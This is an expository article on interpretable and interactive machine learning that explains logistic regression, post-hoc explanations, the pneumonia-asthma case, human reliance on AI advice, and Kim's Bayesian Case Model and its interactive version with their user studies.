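# Interpretable and interactive machine learning for human-machine collaboration

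## What does working together with a learned model involve?

Interpretable and interactive machine learning is the part of computer science that deals with models people can understand and correct. Machine learning means building a program, called a model, from examples instead of writing its rules by hand. Researchers usually judge a model by how often its answers are right. That measure leaves out the people who have to work with the model, such as a doctor reading a risk score or a teacher with two hundred programming assignments to grade. These domain experts know the subject of the data but may know nothing about machine learning.

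People and machine learning systems can work well together because they have different strengths. Kim's (2015) MIT doctoral thesis, *Interactive and Interpretable Machine Learning Models for Human Machine Collaboration*, describes machine learning as good at fine-grained computation on data, and people as better at drawing general knowledge from experience and applying it in other domains. A product recommendation system can work without expert input, since a bad recommendation does little harm. Kim argues that in emergency planning and medicine, the model has to include the expert's knowledge, and that experts will not adopt a system if they cannot see how it works.

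### A model small enough to read

Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will return within thirty days of going home, and it has the records of 5,000 past patients. Each record holds some facts about the patient, which are the features, and the answer to the question of whether the patient came back, which is the label. The 5,000 records are the training data. Take just three features: age, number of hospital stays in the past year, and whether the patient lives alone. A simple model adds them up:

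score = −4 + 0.2 × (age in decades) + 0.6 × (stays in the past year) + 0.8 (if the patient lives alone)

The numbers −4, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8 are the model's parameters. They are invented for this example, but the form of the model, logistic regression, is standard. A learning algorithm searches for the values that bring the model's output closest to what happened to the 5,000 patients. A fixed formula, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), turns the score into a probability. For a 70-year-old with two recent stays who lives alone, the score is −4 + 1.4 + 1.2 + 0.8 = −0.6, so the model predicts a probability of 35%. To find out how good such predictions are, the hospital tests the model on patients whose records were not used in training.

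This model is interpretable because a person can read its parts and follow them to the answer. A nurse can redo the sum with a pencil and ask whether 0.8 is a reasonable weight for living alone. Kim lists three familiar families of interpretable model: weighted sums with few features, like this one; decision trees and lists, which are chains of if-then questions; and models that compare a new case with known examples. A model can belong to one of these families and still be too long for anyone to read, as a weighted sum of four hundred features would be, even though it has the same form as the hospital's.

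A neural network replaces the single sum with many layers of such sums and may have millions of parameters. The nurse can look at every parameter and still not understand how the network produced its output. She can instead use a post-hoc explanation, an account of the model's output that a separate method produces after training. This is often a feature attribution, a score for how much each feature contributed to the output. LIME, a well-known tool, computes these scores by making many slightly altered copies of the patient's record, running the network on all of them, and fitting a small weighted sum to the results. Wondimu, Visser and Buche (2022) call LIME "model-agnostic" in *Interactive Machine Learning*, a review of the field, meaning that it works on any model because it needs only inputs and outputs.

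A post-hoc explanation is a second model that approximates the first, and it can be inaccurate. When the nurse reads "lives alone: +0.8" in the hospital's formula, she sees a number used to calculate the prediction, but the same entry on an attribution chart for a neural network is an estimate of how much living alone contributed to the prediction.

Explanations also differ in how much they cover. "If this patient lived with someone, the model would give 20% instead of 35%" explains one case, while "Living alone adds 0.8 to everybody's score" explains part of the model for every patient. With the weighted sum, anyone who has the general statement can work out the particular one. This doesn't work with a neural network, because the same feature can raise one patient's predicted risk and lower another's. The nurse could study a hundred correct explanations of single cases and still guess wrong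 about what the model will predict for the next patient.

### Inspect, give feedback, update, inspect again

Reading a model is of limited use to someone who can't change it, and in the usual workflow domain experts can't change it directly. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) describes machine-learning practitioners who helped biochemists sort protein structures into groups. The practitioners computed a grouping and called a meeting, where the biochemists objected that two particular proteins didn't belong together, or that some group was too small. The practitioners then adjusted the settings, recomputed the grouping and called another meeting. After repeated rounds of this, they wrote new algorithms that let people try out many groupings in a single sitting.

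This faster arrangement is called interactive machine learning. A person repeatedly inspects a model, gives feedback and sees the updated result. Amershi and colleagues describe the updates as rapid, focused and incremental, meaning that the model changes immediately, in one respect and by a small amount, so the person can connect the change with what they just did.

In the hospital, the nurse might inspect some predictions and notice that the risks look too high for patients who went on to a nursing home. She finds that this is because the records list them as living alone. She gives feedback by correcting those entries, and the algorithm fits the parameters again. She then has to check the predictions again, including those for other patients. Once the nursing-home patients are no longer listed as living alone, the parameter for living alone may well rise, which would change the prediction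 for everyone who does live alone.

What the nurse did is called steering, which means changing what a model does through feedback on its data, its parts or its explanations. *A Review of User Interface Design for Interactive Machine Learning* (Dudley and Kristensson, 2018) separates indirect changes, such as relabelling examples or adding new ones, from direct changes to the parameters. The nurse could also have made a direct change by cutting the 0.8 to 0.5, which would have taken the 70-year-old from 35% to 29%. She could do that only because she knows what the 0.8 stands for. Direct changes therefore depend on interpretability, because a person has to understand a model's parts to correct them, though she can correct its data without understanding the model.

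Crayons was the program that made the loop well known. Fails and Olsen (2003), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, built it so that interface designers could train a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into classes) by painting on images. In one example, the user wants to pick out the skin in a picture of a hand. The user paints a few strokes on the skin and a few on the background, and Crayons trains a classifier and shows how it labels every pixel. The first classifier labels too much of the hand as background, so the user paints over the missed skin. The second labels some background as skin, and after a few more strokes the third is good. Fails and Olsen estimated that 20 images of 77,000 pixels each could yield over a million training examples, but that in practice the number stayed around 100,000, because people painted only where they saw a mistake.

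Training had to be fast because a person with a brush was waiting for the result, whereas conventional machine learning could take days. In a talk also titled *Interactive Machine Learning*, Olsen said that marking up data, training and seeing the result took four to five seconds on many problems.

Fast feedback can still be unclear. ReGroup, a tool that Dudley and Kristensson describe, helps people group their contacts on a social network. It treats each contact the user picks as a positive example and each one the user skips as an implied negative. Dudley and Kristensson warn that leaving an example out doesn't necessarily make it a counterexample. The user may have skipped a cousin by accident, or meant to come back to her.

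Interactive training also changes the person doing it. Amershi and colleagues report on Wekinator, a system that musicians use to train their own gesture-controlled instruments. Students who used it learned to give cleaner examples, and some adjusted their goals to suit what the system could learn. A professional cellist discovered while training it to recognise her bowing that her technique was less precise than she had thought. Amershi and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot study such a system apart from its user. This makes experiments difficult, because a good final model could be due to the algorithm or to the person getting better at teaching.

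### When the algorithm picks the examples

Unlike in Crayons, where the user decides where to paint, in active learning the algorithm chooses which examples the person must label. The aim is to reduce the amount of labeling, which often takes skill and time. Settles (2009), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, notes that marking up speech sound by sound can take 400 times as long as the recording.

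A common strategy, uncertainty sampling, is to ask for the label of the example the current model is least certain about. With two possible labels, that is the example whose predicted probability is nearest 50%. Settles illustrates this with 400 artificial points in two classes. A model trained on 30 labelled points picked at random classified the rest with an accuracy of 0.7. With 30 points picked by uncertainty sampling, the accuracy was 0.9, because the labels went to points near the border between the classes, where they were more informative. The gain was smaller on real messages about baseball and hockey, where 30 labels gave an accuracy of 0.81 with uncertainty sampling and 0.73 with random selection.

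The literature calls the person who supplies these labels an "oracle", but people are poorly suited to this role. Settles recounts an early attempt by Baum and Lang in which the algorithm generated its own images of handwritten characters for people to label. Many of the images mixed several characters, so no label fitted them. Amershi and colleagues describe a study in which Cakmak and colleagues had people teach a robot by example. The robot learned faster when it chose the examples, but the teachers found the stream of questions annoying, and their understanding of how the robot learned got worse. Some said they had lost track of what they were teaching.

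Researchers disagree about what counts as interactive machine learning. Kim includes active learning. Dudley and Kristensson want the user to be the one mainly directing the process, though they allow the program to select examples for review. Asking who chooses the next example settles most cases. The distinction matters because a person who chooses the examples is more likely to keep track of what the model has learned.

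### Where the two ideas came from

People were correcting programs they could understand long before machine learning was common. An expert system imitates a human expert's decisions, typically using rules the expert supplied. TEIRESIAS, which Randall Davis built in the 1970s, let experts who were not programmers extend and repair these rules. It explained its conclusions, asked questions to locate the missing or faulty rule, and checked each new rule against the existing ones. Kim credits it with two-way communication, but argues that expert systems of this sort were weak because they did not learn from large datasets.

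The phrase "interactive machine learning" slightly predates Fails and Olsen, who often get credit for it. Amershi and colleagues credit them with introducing it to researchers in human-computer interaction. Ware, Frank and colleagues had already used it in *Interactive machine learning* (2000), a working paper that became a journal article in 2001. They had people build classifiers entirely by hand in a two-dimensional visual display, without a learning algorithm. Even people who weren't domain experts often built good classifiers when a few features carried most of the information, but standard algorithms had the advantage when the answer depended on many features in combination. Ware and colleagues also made an early link to interpretability, remarking that small models made by experts would generally be easier to understand than automatic ones.

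In 2015, Kim proposed making that link the main goal. She sorted earlier work by the direction in which information flowed. Active learning and related methods passed it from people to models, while interpretable models passed it only from models to people. Some systems for grouping documents accepted richer feedback, but in terms such as keyword weights, which suit a machine-learning specialist better than a teacher. Her own model presents its groupings through real examples and takes corrections in the same form.

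### A better model, a better-informed person, a better decision

A successful session with the nurse could mean that the model now predicts better on new patients, that she understands the model better, or that she makes better decisions about which patients to telephone after they go home. People in this field often conflate these outcomes, but each needs its own test. Researchers can test her understanding, for example, by asking her to predict the model's output for patients she hasn't seen. Cakmak's robot learned faster while its teachers understood it less. Wondimu and colleagues cite an experiment by Honeycutt and colleagues, which found that giving feedback can lower people's trust in a model and their estimate of its accuracy, whether or not the feedback improved the model. The nurse could therefore take less notice of the model even if her feedback had improved it.

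Decisions need a yardstick, and there are two in common use. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, call it augmentation when person and AI together do better than the person alone, and synergy when they do better than the person alone and the AI alone. They illustrate the gap with two tasks from a single research project that used the same set-up for both. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. That is augmentation without synergy. In classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%, which is synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task than the AI are also better at judging when to trust it. (Across the 106 experiments they pooled, they found augmentation on average and no synergy.)

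Synergy is the natural standard when the job could go to either the person or the model, whichever is better. That often isn't possible. Where law, ethics or safety requires a person to decide, augmentation may be enough.

Whether a team reaches either standard depends a good deal on how the person treats the AI's advice. Overreliance is following advice that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting advice that is right. Appropriate reliance avoids both, which, as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) stresses, requires the ability to tell right advice from wrong. A good score doesn't prove that ability. If the people in the hotel task had accepted every AI verdict, they would have scored 73% instead of 69% while using no judgement of their own and overrelying as much as possible.

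Measuring reliance is awkward too. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that a record of whether people's final answers match the AI's cannot separate those who relied on the advice from those who would have said the same anyway. One remedy is to take a first answer before showing the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) does this with four outcomes that it adopts from Schemmer and colleagues:

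| First answer | AI advice | What the person does | Name of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Keeps the first answer | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Changes it | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Changes it | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps the first answer | Incorrect self-reliance |

"Over-reliance" in this table is narrower than following wrong advice in general. A doctor who was already wrong before seeing wrong advice that agreed with her appears in none of the four rows. If a study shows the advice from the start, researchers can't identify her and will count her as over-reliant, although she would have made the same mistake alone.

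## Why would people need to understand and correct an accurate model?

The hospital's readmission model may do well when tested on patients kept out of training. This test measures the model's accuracy on similar patients who get the same care, but some patients will get different care once the hospital acts on the predictions. The hospital may also have goals that nobody wrote into the model's objective, its nurses know things that are missing from the records, and somebody has to answer for the decisions. People give all of these as reasons to understand a model, though some are better reasons to test it differently.

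### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project in which several institutions tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the low-risk ones as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one set of patients, against 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived, so guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1.

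The project also tried a program that learned if-then rules. Its predictions were less accurate, but people could read the rules. According to one rule, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. Their risk is much higher without hospital care, but the rule matched the records because patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that followed the rule might have sent them home without the care that had kept their risk low.

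The researchers were sure that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to remove it, such as dropping the asthma feature or training without asthmatic patients. But they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women also got unusually aggressive treatment, for example, a network might predict a lower risk for them because they were pregnant. They used logistic regression instead, which had also learned the asthma pattern but could be corrected by changing one weight. Its AUC was 0.09 lower than the neural networks' on one set of patients and about 0.02 lower on another.

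Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more flexible readable model on the second set, which had 14,199 patients. The asthma pattern appeared again. The fear of other hidden patterns also proved reasonable, because the model predicted lower risks for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, two patterns that the original project had not recognised as problems. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, had received earlier and more aggressive care.

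The usual kind of test would not have exposed any of this. The test patients came from the same records and had received the same care, so a model gets a higher test score for predicting that asthma lowers risk, as Caruana (2022) points out in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*. Withholding intensive care from some asthmatic patients to see what happens would be unethical. A doctor who already suspected the problem could have tested a neural network without understanding it, by entering the same patient with and without asthma and comparing the predicted risks. The researchers came to suspect the problem because they could read the rule. The case is good evidence that understanding a model helps people find errors they hadn't thought to test for, but weaker evidence that they need that understanding for errors they already know about.

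Whether the pattern is an error depends on how the model is used. Caruana calls the unrepaired model a good one for health insurers, who presumably want to know what will happen to patients under the usual care. But if the model is used to decide who gets that care, asthma is a spurious feature, meaning an input that predicts the answer in the training data for a reason that will not hold in practice.

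Better testing can catch some spurious features. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, recounts how Zech and colleagues found a neural network picking up the word "portable" on X-ray images, which described the equipment, not the patient's anatomy. Testing the network on images from a hospital that labels its X-rays differently could expose this. Such a test might miss the asthma pattern, because the second hospital probably sends its asthmatic patients to intensive care as well.

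People also can't learn why a pattern exists just by reading the model. In the pneumonia model, risk jumps at about age 67. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement may have changed patients' activity or insurance, but they can't rule out other variables or noise as the cause. Someone who knew how hospitals treat asthma had to explain the asthma rule.

### When the objective leaves something out

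A model can also predict accurately but serve the wrong goal. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) argues that people need interpretability when the formal statement of a problem is incomplete, meaning that it leaves out something they care about. Its example is a clinical system that optimises cholesterol control without considering whether patients will stick to the treatment.

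Incompleteness differs from uncertainty. A system that combines sensor readings to locate a missile may give an uncertain position, but it can quantify that uncertainty so an operator can take it into account. The cholesterol system can't quantify the effect of the missing consideration, because that consideration was never part of the calculation.

Doshi-Velez and Kim find the same gap elsewhere. Engineers cannot list every situation in which a complex system might fail. A bank may want to lend fairly but be unable to express "fair" as a formula, or it may guard against the kinds of discrimination it thought of and miss another. Scientists often want knowledge from a model, but knowledge has no complete formal definition. Even well-defined goals, such as privacy and accuracy, can conflict in ways that people have to settle case by case.

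The argument also implies that some systems need no explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim exempt systems whose mistakes have no serious consequences, and systems that people have studied and validated well enough in real use to trust despite their imperfections. One of their examples is aircraft collision avoidance, on which lives depend, so high stakes alone do not create a need for understanding.

Doshi-Velez and Kim's argument is conceptual, and they do not test whether people who read explanations notice missing objectives. Noticing an absence may well be harder than noticing a strange rule. A doctor reading the cholesterol model would have to realise that it leaves out whether patients take their pills. The hospital could then start recording this and measure the model against it as well. Doshi-Velez and Kim acknowledge that once fairness and privacy researchers had formalised some of their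 criteria, they made rigorous progress without interpretability. Understanding a model is most useful here for finding missing objectives, and researchers can then do much of the checking with tests.

### Knowledge outside the data

Suppose the nurse learns that the 70-year-old's daughter is moving in with him on Friday. The record still lists him as living alone, so she subtracts the 0.8 that the formula added for that. If she learns instead that he can't afford his medicine, the adjustment is harder. The formula has no term for this, which is a reason to raise his risk estimate. But missed medicine may have caused his two recent hospital stays, which the formula already counts. A readable model lets her see that she might count the same problem twice, but it doesn't give her the right number.

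Judges face a harder version of this problem with COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will be arrested again. Rudin reports that the score ignores the seriousness of the current crime, which judges are supposed to weigh in themselves, and that many judges may not know this. Because the company keeps the formula secret, even a judge who knows can't work out how much to adjust for it.

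Combining outside knowledge with a score requires some understanding of the model, at least of which factors it counts and how heavily. But the nurse's adjustments could make the predictions worse. London, in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*, cites robust evidence that clinicians routinely overestimate their ability at diagnosis and prediction and underestimate statistical methods. The hospital could test her adjustments by recording both her figure and the model's and comparing them with what happened to the patients.

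Experts can be wrong about general patterns as well. In *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020), the head of a consulting firm described clients' "superstitions", firmly held beliefs that turned out to be false. Another interviewee could constrain a model to match an expectation, for instance that a higher test score never counts against an applicant. If accuracy then dropped sharply, she knew to investigate, because either the expectation or the model could be wrong.

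### Who answers for the decision?

A person who acts on a model's output may have to justify it to a patient, a customer or a court. Article 14 of the EU AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, spot malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also stay aware of the tendency to rely on it automatically.

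These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force that July and postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

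Article 14 does not require an interpretable model. A provider could explain much of what a system can and cannot do through test results, such as error rates for different groups of patients. It is harder to interpret a single output, or judge when to override it, from error rates alone. The article also gives overseers power over outputs but does not require that they be able to correct the model, so a hospital could comply while its nurses overrode the same mistake every week. Overseers can also fail to notice when they should override a system.

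An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation, restricts decisions made entirely by machine, and Rudin describes it as governing a "right to an explanation". She objects that the law leaves unclear whether the explanation must be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. For example, a bank might give a rejected borrower a plausible reason that played no part in the decision.

Sometimes the affected person mainly needs to check the facts. COMPAS uses more than 130 inputs. Rudin calculates that if staff mistype 1% of them, more than half of all forms will contain at least one error. A defendant who could see the entries might catch a mistake without understanding the formula, but he would need to know how the formula uses that entry to argue that the mistake changed the result.

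### What practitioners use interpretability for

Hong and colleagues interviewed 22 people, mostly data scientists or machine-learning engineers, from 20 companies in fields including banking, healthcare and transport. They described three broad uses of interpretability: checking and improving models, supporting decisions and discovery, and winning trust. A very large proportion also named legal compliance as a main reason for it.

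Builders often checked their models with people whom Hong and colleagues call "model breakers", including domain experts. Together they collected cases where they knew how the model should behave. Much of this work is testing, and the experts decide what to test. A doctor working on a model of patient deaths said that high accuracy wasn't enough, because he also had to prevent catastrophic mistakes, such as failing to treat a critically ill patient.

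Some companies built models mainly to learn from them. A data scientist at a social media company wanted to know which parts of the service were associated with users coming back, and cared less about predicting exactly who would. A researcher in manufacturing had a model that detected faults in oil pumps. Stopping a pump costs money, and a manager will ask why it stopped, so the team needed to know what caused a fault as well as when one occurred. Testing these models cannot give the companies the understanding they want.

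Trust came up in nearly every interview. Many participants said that persuading colleagues to trust a model often took priority over their own need to understand it. Using explanations to persuade can conflict with the other two uses, because an explanation can win trust for a poor model as easily as for a good one. One participant worried that people in his organisation trusted AI largely because everyone around them seemed to.

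The interviews show what practitioners want from interpretability, but don't measure whether they get it. Hong and colleagues recruited people with experience of the subject through acquaintances and their contacts, so the results don't show how common each use is. They also heard mostly from people who build models, and much less from people who use the finished models.

### Can tested accuracy be enough?

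Rudin, who sat on Kim's thesis committee, argues that high-stakes decisions call for models that are interpretable from the start, rather than black boxes with explanations added afterward. She calls a model a black box if it is secret or too complicated for anyone to follow. Her main claims are that interpretable models usually need not be less accurate and that explanations of black boxes are unreliable.

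Rudin's evidence on accuracy is strongest for data in tables with meaningful columns. On records from Broward County, Florida, COMPAS had error rates similar to those of a three-rule model, which predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three priors. On a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid, Rudin found that algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset. The team gained much more by interpreting the results, finding faults in the data and correcting them. Caruana and colleagues' readable model also performed well on the pneumonia data, with an AUC of 0.857, slightly above the 0.846 and 0.849 of two harder-to-read models.

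The case is less settled for images, where Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains and that interpretability is harder to define. She thinks developers can still build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy. She also concedes that interpretable models can take more computing, expertise and analyst time.

Rudin's second claim is that any explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the black box perfectly, people could use the explanation instead. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, its user doesn't know which 10% to distrust. An explanation can also produce the same output as the model in a different way. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, with race as one of the inputs, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that race is correlated with age and criminal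 history, so the simple model could match the scores even if COMPAS never used race. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* responds to this kind of criticism by arguing that approximate explanations can still help doctors understand a system well enough to use it, make more accurate decisions with it and justify those decisions.

Rudin suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Her milder proposal would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. This seems easier to defend, since it would produce evidence on the disputed question of whether interpretable models can match black boxes in accuracy.

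London instead sees the high stakes as a reason to put tested accuracy first, as medicine already does. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and they are still unsure how lithium steadies mood. Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed the theory was false. On this view, a hospital that rejects the more accurate model because nobody can understand it will harm patients the better predictions would have helped. Hatherley and co-authors, who defend interpretability in medicine, report that critics have called the preference for it a possible "lethal prejudice".

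The comparison with drugs holds only if the model has had a comparable test. A drug trial gives patients the drug and records what happens to them. The pneumonia researchers had tested their networks' predictions on past patients, which is a much weaker test. A trial in which some patients were admitted or sent home on a network's advice might have exposed the asthma problem, but only after asthmatic patients had been harmed. If few patients had asthma, the average result could still have looked good.

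London's objection does not apply when an interpretable model is as accurate as the black box, because choosing it gives up no accuracy. The choice is harder when the more accurate model is the one nobody can understand, as may happen with medical scans. Blackman, reviewing the arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explainability. For a scan-reading network that advises a doctor, the best substitute for understanding would be a trial in ordinary use, with results reported separately for different groups of patients, and a new test whenever the hospital changes its equipment.

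## Can a model explain itself, and be corrected, through examples?

The readable models described so far consist of sums or rules. Kim's thesis explores models that describe a group of cases by giving one of them as an example. Telling a nurse that a new patient is like Mr Alvarez conveys a lot in a few words, as long as she knows Mr Alvarez and how the two are alike.

Kim chose examples because experienced people seem to think with them. In studies she cites, skilled decision makers in the fire service matched a new situation to typical cases and did what had usually worked in them. In case-based reasoning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program stores solved problems and answers a new one by finding similar cases. Kim cites research in which people had more confidence in the program's answer when they saw a similar case than when they saw the answer alone or the rule behind it.

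*Overlooked and Underutilized* (2026), a paper on explaining models of tabular data, uses Rosch's psychological theory of categories to support the use of examples. It argues that people judge by similarity to a typical member, whereas most classifiers draw boundaries. Someone who sees only the boundaries has to imagine a typical case and may rely on biased assumptions to do so. Judging by similarity can also mislead people, because a case can look typical of a group and still be unlikely to belong to it.

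Case-based reasoning needs cases that somebody has already solved. Kim wanted a program that could find groups in unlabeled data, and good examples of each group.

### A group, its example and the features that matter

Clustering means sorting unlabeled data into groups. A common tool is the mixture model, which assumes that each group has its own probabilities for the values of each feature. An algorithm then searches for the groups most likely to have produced the data. The output is a long table of probabilities, which even specialists may struggle to interpret.

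Kim's Bayesian Case Model (BCM), also presented in a separate paper, *The Bayesian Case Model* (2015), adds a prototype and a subspace to each group. The prototype, p, is the real observation that best represents the group. The subspace, w, marks each feature 1 if it matters to the group and 0 if it doesn't. When Kim ran BCM on a collection of recipes, one group had "Generic chili recipe" as its prototype, with beer, chili powder and tomato marked 1. The recipe also contains garlic, onion and salt, which were marked 0, presumably because many other dishes contain them.

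BCM assumes that the data arose in the following way:

1. Each group gets one observation, picked at random, as its prototype.
2. For each feature of each group, a weighted coin decides whether the feature matters. The chance that it does is q.
3. Each group gets a set of probabilities for the values of each feature. If the feature matters, these strongly favour the prototype's value.
4. Each observation mixes the groups in its own proportions. For each of its features, a random draw by those proportions picks a group, and that group's probabilities then produce the value.

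The third step does most of the work. Every possible value v of a feature gets a weight:

g(v) = λ(1 + c · 1[w = 1 and p = v])

The term 1[...] equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Kim often set λ to 1 and c to 50. Suppose the feature is colour, which can be red, blue or yellow, and the prototype is blue. If colour matters for the group, blue gets a weight of 51 and the other colours get 1 each. The weights define a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to draw a set of probabilities. Each value's expected probability is its share of the total weight, so blue's is 51/53, or about 96%. If colour doesn't matter, all three weights are 1 and each colour has an expected probability of 1/3. A larger c makes the features that matter more likely to match the prototype.

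Only the observations are visible at the start, so an algorithm has to work back to the prototypes, subspaces and group labels. Kim used Gibbs sampling, which begins with random guesses and revises them one at a time, drawing each from its probabilities given the current state of the others. For one feature of one observation, the probability of group s is proportional to

(α/S + n₁) × (g(v) + n₂) / (G + n₃)

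Here S is the number of groups, α is a constant, and n₁ is the number of the observation's other features already in group s. Within that group, n₂ is the number of times this feature has the value v, n₃ is the count of all its values, and G is the sum of the weights g. A feature therefore tends to join the group that contains its observation's other features and where its value is common.

The algorithm decides whether a feature matters by comparing how probable the group's values would be if it did and if it didn't. In a group with a blue prototype and ten colour values, ten blues are about 46 times as probable if colour matters as if it doesn't. Five blues and five reds are about 470 times as probable if colour doesn't matter. The algorithm combines this ratio with the starting odds from q, which are four to one in favour of the feature mattering when q is 0.8.

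On images of handwritten digits, the sampler first marked pixels near the edges, because they are blank in most images. Later it marked pixels that distinguish one digit from another, including blank ones. For instance, a 7 is blank on the left, where a 9 would have its loop. One group of digits mixed 5s with 3s.

Kim compared BCM with latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a widely used topic model that describes each group by its most probable words. After 1,000 rounds of sampling, she passed each model's groups to a standard classifier. BCM reached 77% accuracy on a sample of the digits, and LDA reached 76% on the full set, so using prototypes did not seem to reduce accuracy.

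### The recipe test

To find out whether people understood the groups better, Kim asked 24 participants to classify 16 recipes each. They saw the ingredients of a new dish, without its name or instructions, and chose its group from four to six options. Half the questions represented each group by the ingredients of a BCM prototype, and the other half by an equally long list of LDA's top ingredients. In one question, the new dish contained cream cheese, sour cream and peach, and one group's prototype contained cream cheese, sour cream, crackers and pie filling.

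Participants chose correctly 85.9% of the time with BCM's prototypes (165 of 192 answers) and 71.3% of the time with LDA (137 of 192). They took about 32 seconds per question, with no significant difference between the models, and showed no significant preference for either model in questionnaires.

Kim and an independent analyst had decided the right answers by hand, and both models had grouped every recipe as they did. The task was therefore close to forward simulation, in which a person predicts the model's output.

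This is good evidence for prototypes, but not for the whole of BCM, because Kim left out the subspaces and showed participants the full ingredient list without marking the ingredients that mattered. Prototypes probably helped because their ingredients go together in one dish, while a topic's top ingredients may never all appear in the same recipe. Recipes also suit this kind of explanation, since almost anyone can recognise a cheesecake from its ingredients. A prototype from an unfamiliar subject might mean much less. The reported significance is somewhat uncertain too, because Kim's test statistic of 12.15 comes from treating all 384 answers as independent, although each person gave 16 of them.

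### Telling the model which grouping is useful

The same data can often support several groupings equally well. A shop could group its customers by what they buy or by where they live. If its sales teams each cover a region, grouping by region is more useful, but the model's measure of fit can't show that.

Kim, Glassman and colleagues (2015) developed iBCM, an interactive version of BCM that lets the user supply this knowledge. The user can choose a different prototype for a group, or mark a feature as important or unimportant. For each change, they say whether they are "somewhat confident" or "very confident". The user needs to know the data but not the statistics behind the model, such as Dirichlet distributions.

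Kim's thesis gives the update rules for features. If the user is somewhat confident that a feature matters, its prior probability q rises from 0.8 to 0.8 × H, capped at 1. Kim specifies only that H is greater than 1, but its value makes a big difference. If H is 1.1, the prior odds that the feature matters rise from 4 to 1 to about 7 to 1, which a group with five blue and five red values would easily outweigh. If H is 1.25 or more, q reaches 1, and no amount of data could outweigh the user's suggestion. When the user is very confident, iBCM skips the prior and fixes w at the value they chose.

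iBCM resets the labels before it resumes sampling. Gibbs sampling moves in small steps and can get stuck, so changing one setting alone might leave the groups much as they were. If the user marks colour as important to a group with a yellow prototype, iBCM moves the colour label of every yellow item to that group. It assigns the labels that the feedback doesn't cover to random groups. The sampler then revises both the labels and the subspaces if the feedback was low-confidence, but only the labels if it was high-confidence.

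The data can still lead to a result the user didn't want. When a user says with low confidence that a feature doesn't matter and the sampler marks it as important again, the program displays the disagreement and suggests repeating the feedback with high confidence if the user feels strongly. It can also describe the new groups, such as by reporting that the 101 items in a group differ on one feature but mostly share another. The program writes these messages by filling in blanks in fixed text. Kim later proposed full conversation between people and models.

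A user's high confidence doesn't guarantee a good grouping. Kim gives the example of a user who insists that film length is important when the films don't group usefully by length. The program will keep the feature marked as important, but the groups may look nothing like what the user expected.

### Did people get the groups they wanted?

Kim tested iBCM on eight sets of simple items that varied in shape, pattern and sometimes colour. Each set had several equally good groupings. Participants first said how they wanted to group the items, then rated how well BCM's grouping matched their intention on a five-point scale. They then corrected the grouping with iBCM as often as they liked and rated the result.

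Kim reports significantly higher ratings after the corrections for all eight sets, but her z values, from 6.08 to 6.13, are too high for the test she describes. With 24 participants, a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares each person's ratings before and after, cannot give a z value above √24, or about 4.9. She may have run a different test or counted the answers differently. Her description of the design also mentions four groups of four people, which would make 16. She doesn't give the ratings themselves, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

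Even with correct statistics, the comparison would be a weak test of iBCM. BCM picked one of several equally likely groupings without knowing which one the participant wanted, so any working control would have raised the ratings. The experiment does suggest that people without training in machine learning could use the controls. It can't show whether iBCM helps when a person's preference conflicts with the data, because Kim chose data that fitted several preferences equally well.

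In the other, more realistic test, twelve teachers of introductory Python courses used iBCM to prepare homework review sessions from students' programs, such as different solutions for multiplying two lists of numbers and adding up the results. A tool called OverCode first gave the same name to variables that did the same job. Each program then became a list of the variable names and Python keywords it contained. Teachers could click on a word like "while" to mark it as important, or make a student's program the prototype of a group.

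The teachers had ten minutes per assignment to list the approaches students had taken. Kim compared iBCM with a version of BCM that had a button for showing another ready-made grouping. This was a fairer baseline than a single fixed grouping, since the teachers could look for one they liked.

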